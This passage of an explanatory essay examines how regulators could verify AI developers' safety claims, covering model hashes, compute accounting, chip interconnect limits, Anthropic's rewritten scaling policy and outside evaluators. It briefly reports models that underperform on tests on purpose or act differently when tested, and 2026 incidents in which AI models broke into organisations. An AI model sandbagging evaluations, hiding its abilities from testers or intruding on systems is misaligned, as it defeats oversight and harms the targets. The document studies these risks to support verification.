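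A regulator would mainly use such proofs to link a released model to the one that was tested. Developers often change a model between outside testing and release, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey of how governments could check each other's AI projects. Comparing hashes would reveal any change but not whether it mattered. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure log of changes, which could let a developer prove that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. Someone would still have to decide how much change is acceptable, because a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

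Proving that a company followed a procedure works well if the procedure is a program. In the proof-of-guardrail experiment, a chip attested that a safety filter had run on a reply. Jin and colleagues wanted to spare users from relying on an auditor, so their design relies on the cloud company that already runs the service. But somebody also has to decide which filter is good enough. Most users will never examine a filter's code, so Jin and colleagues recommend that users insist on filters that the research community considers best practice, which leaves them dependent on that community's judgement.

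AI companies make many of their promises in ordinary language rather than code. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. Earlier editions listed the controls required at each level of danger. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models, so since February 2026 it has instead described the kind of argument a developer should make that its system is safe. It acknowledges that developers may disagree greatly about what counts as a good risk assessment. The new approach may lead to better decisions, but a computer can't check whether an argument is strong enough.

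Anthropic also promises that about once a year it will commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it and still release a dangerous model.

### A proof that a model passed a test

A proof can show that a committed model got a certain score, but the score may be misleading. Scher and Thiergart list several reasons. Evaluators may lack the time or access to bring out everything the model can do. The developer may make the model perform badly on purpose, or the model may do so itself. The tests may omit a whole category of danger, and some dangers appear only once people use the model. For sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out a model's full abilities.

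Testing can be inconclusive even when nobody hides anything. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. But these results don't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic knew exactly which models it had tested. A proof would have made a regulator more confident that the results were genuine, but the results would still have been ambiguous.

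That extra confidence is more useful when the test is good. Suppose a tenth of new models are dangerous, a test passes 90% of the safe ones, and a developer whose model fails has a 20% chance of lying about it. The table gives the chance that a model is dangerous after its developer reports a pass:

| | Regulator relies on the developer's word | Regulator has a proof of the result |
|---|---|---|
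| The test catches 60% of dangerous models | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| The test catches 90% of dangerous models | 3.3% | 1.2% |

The proof removes about a fifth of the remaining risk with the weaker test and more than 60% with the better one. Proofs would matter more if developers lied more often, but with these invented figures, improving the test reduces the risk more than adding a proof to the weaker test.

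### Models and training runs that nobody mentions

Proofs about declared training runs, like an exchange's proof of reserves, cover only what has been disclosed, so a regulator needs another way to find what a developer has left out.

The AI incidents of 2026 suggest that omissions can come to light through newspapers, victims and a company's own staff. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test in May. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its own AI was responsible. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. All of these cases involved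 break-ins, and a hidden model that attacks nobody would be harder to notice.

Unlike a secret loan, though, a secret training run needs a lot of chips. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer has can ask what all of them were doing, a method called compute accounting. Let C be the number of chips and h the hours in the period. Let V be the chip-hours that the inspector has confirmed as permitted work, and T the fewest chip-hours that a forbidden run would need. The developer cannot have hidden such a run if

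C × h − V < T

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and a forbidden run would need 20 million chip-hours. In 90 days the chips provide 216 million chip-hours, so the developer must account for about 91% of them to rule out the run. A developer with a million chips would have to account for more than 99%. The required share also rises whenever researchers find a way to train the same model with less computation.

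Records may not be precise enough to verify how a developer used its chips. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer's chips perform 1.5 times as many operations as it reports. A third of the chips' work would then be missing from the report, far more than the 9% that a developer with 100,000 chips could leave unexplained.

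The inspector also needs the right value for C. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory. But millions of older chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central effort to track them. Stolen chips are hard to find because from a distance they look like other computer equipment. Satellite images can show a large data centre under construction, but probably not whether it will hold AI chips.

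Physically limiting the connection speed between groups of chips could make part of the accounting unnecessary. Thousands of chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange large updates to its weights. A finished model can run on a few dozen or a few hundred chips, with little but text going in and out. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still serve users, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without reading any of the company's code. The limit would become less effective if developers learned to train over slower connections, and a strict limit could also prevent permitted work with images or video.

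Even with all of these measures, a regulator would have to trust the inspectors and the chip factories. It would also need people inside the company to report dangerous work that takes few chips, such as fine-tuning a finished model.

### A pledge to pause, and its removal

A developer can withdraw a commitment about its future conduct, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The original policy, published in September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The new version dropped that pledge, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

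Anthropic gives three reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to provide the safeguards the most capable models would need. For example, the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have set requirements that were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. The policy also argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

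Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay further work until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Both commitments depend on what Anthropic believes about its rivals, which outsiders can't check.

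Most of Anthropic's other plans are now "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the outcome of one goal, set in February, to become at least as good at finding ways around its own safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. On 19 October, Anthropic announced that it had met the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. Anyone can read the original wording and see that the company did not quietly weaken it. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, so readers have to take its word for the result.

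Cryptography would not have preserved the pledge to pause, because Anthropic held the equivalent of an upgrade key. A published hash would have proved only what the 2023 policy said, which nobody disputed. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice, whereas under L2BEAT's stage 1, users get at least seven days to withdraw before an ordinary change. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 2 April, about five weeks after version 3.0.

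A company could make a pledge costlier to break by placing a deposit in a smart contract. By the rule for dishonest insiders, breaking the pledge pays if the gain exceeds the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it. The stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion in late November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If ignoring a pause were worth 1% of that, or $13 billion, and the company had a 50% chance of losing its deposit, the deposit would have to exceed $26 billion to deter it. An oracle would also have to decide whether the company had broken its pledge, so the problem of judging safety would remain.

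Special hardware could enforce a pledge more directly. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, sealed in a box with an AI chip, that could block unlicensed work and destroy the chip if someone tampered with the box. The processor would act before any harm occurred, like a Bitcoin node that rejects an invalid block. But nobody can list every dangerous kind of training in advance, so the design lets an international authority change the rules remotely. That authority would hold an upgrade key to every chip with such a processor.

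### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Defenders and critics of the rewrite disagree about what the old policy had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on the promises, and that breaking them makes later cooperation between companies and governments harder. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly and in advance.

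The defence is right about the text, but Mowshowitz's point about reliance is still valid. Users of a smart contract can likewise know that someone holds an upgrade key and still expect that person not to use it against them. A pledge would be easier to rely on if it stated who could change it, for what reasons and after how much notice.

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back the general release of new advanced models and delaying its next training run from November to January. He called the six-week delay a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects. The company will also try waiting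 14 days before using its newest models to develop more powerful ones.

The delay is evidence that a company may choose caution when no written pledge compels it to. Anyone who relies on such caution is trusting Anthropic's judgement, including about when to stop waiting. Amodei has proposed a law that would extend the 14 days to between 60 and 90. A developer could not waive that period on its own, the way Anthropic can abandon its voluntary wait.

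### Where the comparison with blockchains breaks down

AI is harder to verify than a cryptocurrency in several ways. A node can apply a ledger's rules without judgement, but there is no agreed formal definition of a "safe" model. Scher and Thiergart focus on the size of training runs partly because size is easier to measure than danger. They accept that a large run may be safe and that a small one may become dangerous as methods improve.

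The weights of the most capable AI models are also secret, so very few people can search them for flaws the way thieves search public smart contracts. A long period without a known failure is therefore weaker evidence of safety for these models than for smart contracts.

Unlike a ledger entry, which stays the same when a node reads it, a model may behave differently during a test. Anthropic warns in its policy that future AI systems may do much of the research behind their own safety assessments. Analysts would then have to consider the possibility that "much of the key evidence is suspect".

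Mistakes with AI may also be harder to reverse. People have reversed or repaid some blockchain thefts, but no council could undo a pandemic caused by an engineered virus.

Other differences make AI developers easier to hold to account than the people who rob blockchains. There are few leading developers, and they are identifiable companies with offices and assets. A court can question their staff and demand documents, but it can do very little to North Korean hackers. Bitcoin's designers deliberately avoided relying on courts, but AI regulators have no reason to do the same. Regulators also have more time than a blockchain node, which has to accept or reject a block within moments. A government could delay a model's release for months.

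Most of these advantages disappear if the developer is a government. Scher and Thiergart consider this case and assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade inspection. No national court could compel the United States or China to open a secret laboratory. Chips would still be traceable, as long as the countries that make them cooperated.

### What it would take to verify an international agreement

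Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible each method of verification was and estimated how long it would take to develop. These are some of their ratings:

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of who owns AI chips and where they are | High | Under 1 year |
| Protection for whistleblowers | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with AI developers' staff | High | Under 1 year |
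| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Locating chips by how quickly they answer signals | High | 2–4 years |
| Showing that the tested model is the deployed one | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Re-running parts of a declared training run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors attached to AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |
| AI that provably stays within a safety specification | Medium | 3–15 years |

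These are rough judgements from 2024, and they assume that governments strongly want an agreement. A registry that takes less than a year to design could take much longer to negotiate.

The verification methods that need the least development depend mostly on people with access. Inspectors count chips and install cameras, and employees report what they have seen. Scher and Thiergart propose asylum for whistleblowers and reporting channels that can withstand surveillance by a hostile state. They value such witnesses because a person can recognise a breach of a loosely worded promise, while most technical checks cover only narrow claims. Governments would have to trust the witnesses, or at least be able to compare several witnesses' reports.

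To have part of a training run checked by re-running it, the developer has to supply its code and data, which governments may come to guard as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. The check would therefore take place in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Such a data centre is the kind of trusted third party that Szabo called a security hole.

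Imperfect verification can still be useful. Scher and Thiergart want it to make cheating at least a hundred times as hard, for example by making a forbidden training run take a hundred times as long. They think several imperfect methods together could form an effective regime, though not one that could withstand superintelligent AI. They write that strong verification is crucial whether the motto is "trust but verify" or "distrust and verify". Many of their methods have more in common with Reagan's missile treaty than with Bitcoin, although the second motto sounds like Bitcoin's. For example, they cite the inspection rules of START, a later nuclear treaty, for joint monitoring of everything that passes through a facility's gates.

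### Evaluators and auditors in 2026

Several AI companies have begun to rely on outside people rather than proofs. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). An evaluator with that much access might notice an undeclared model or a test that misses the main danger, neither of which a cryptographic proof rules out.

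The public then has to trust the evaluators, so it matters who chooses them. Anthropic's policy separately provides for outside reviews of the risk reports in which it assesses the dangers of its models. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on AI developers. They receive the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

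Anthropic requires such a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company decides whether a model meets this definition. None of its models did in February 2026, although it was already running trial reviews. The chief executive and the responsible officer normally make the final decision about a model, whatever the reviewers think. The arrangement shares a weakness with audits of smart contracts, in that the organisation under review chooses the reviewer and defines the task.

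President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Scripps News describes it as the companies committing to police themselves. It gives nobody the power to stop a company that ignored its auditor, though the company would risk embarrassment.

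Laws can make some of this compulsory. California, New York and the European Union have started to require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, as Anthropic notes. In his November essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. Licensing would give developers less choice over who does the testing. The public would then have to trust the government to license competent testers and to resist pressure from companies whose success it may consider a national interest.

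Evaluators and proofs can also support each other. An evaluator who tests a model in March cannot directly check which model customers are using in June. If the company's servers attest to the hash of the model they run, she can detect a change, though she still has to judge whether her test was any good.

### Whether less trust is worth having

Defenders of blockchains say reducing trust is worthwhile even if nobody can eliminate it, and the same argument applies here. Suppose each of the five claims has an independent 10% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If proofs settled which model gave an answer and whether the developer followed its procedure, three uncertain claims would remain, and the chance would fall to 27%. A developer that lies about one thing is more likely to lie about another, so the real figures would differ. Still, the developer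 would have fewer ways to deceive the regulator, provided the regulator gave up nothing in exchange.

Partial guarantees can also avoid the problem of defining safety. Buterin's example was a proof that a program cannot take a certain kind of action in less than seven days. A similar rule for AI chips might delay the start of any very large training run, giving people time to examine the plans. The rule would not have to identify dangerous models.

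Verification may be most valuable between competitors. Anthropic abandoned its unconditional pledge partly because rivals might not slow down too, but it still promises to match competitors if it has strong evidence that they have contained the risk. Such evidence is hard to get now. If developers could check each other's chips, training runs and safeguards, each could make a promise that would be too risky to make alone. They would still need people to judge the safeguards, but they would depend less on each other's word.

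The danger is that an official with a limited budget might accept proofs instead of sending inspectors. She would then have excellent evidence about the models a company had declared, but no one on site to notice any it had not declared.
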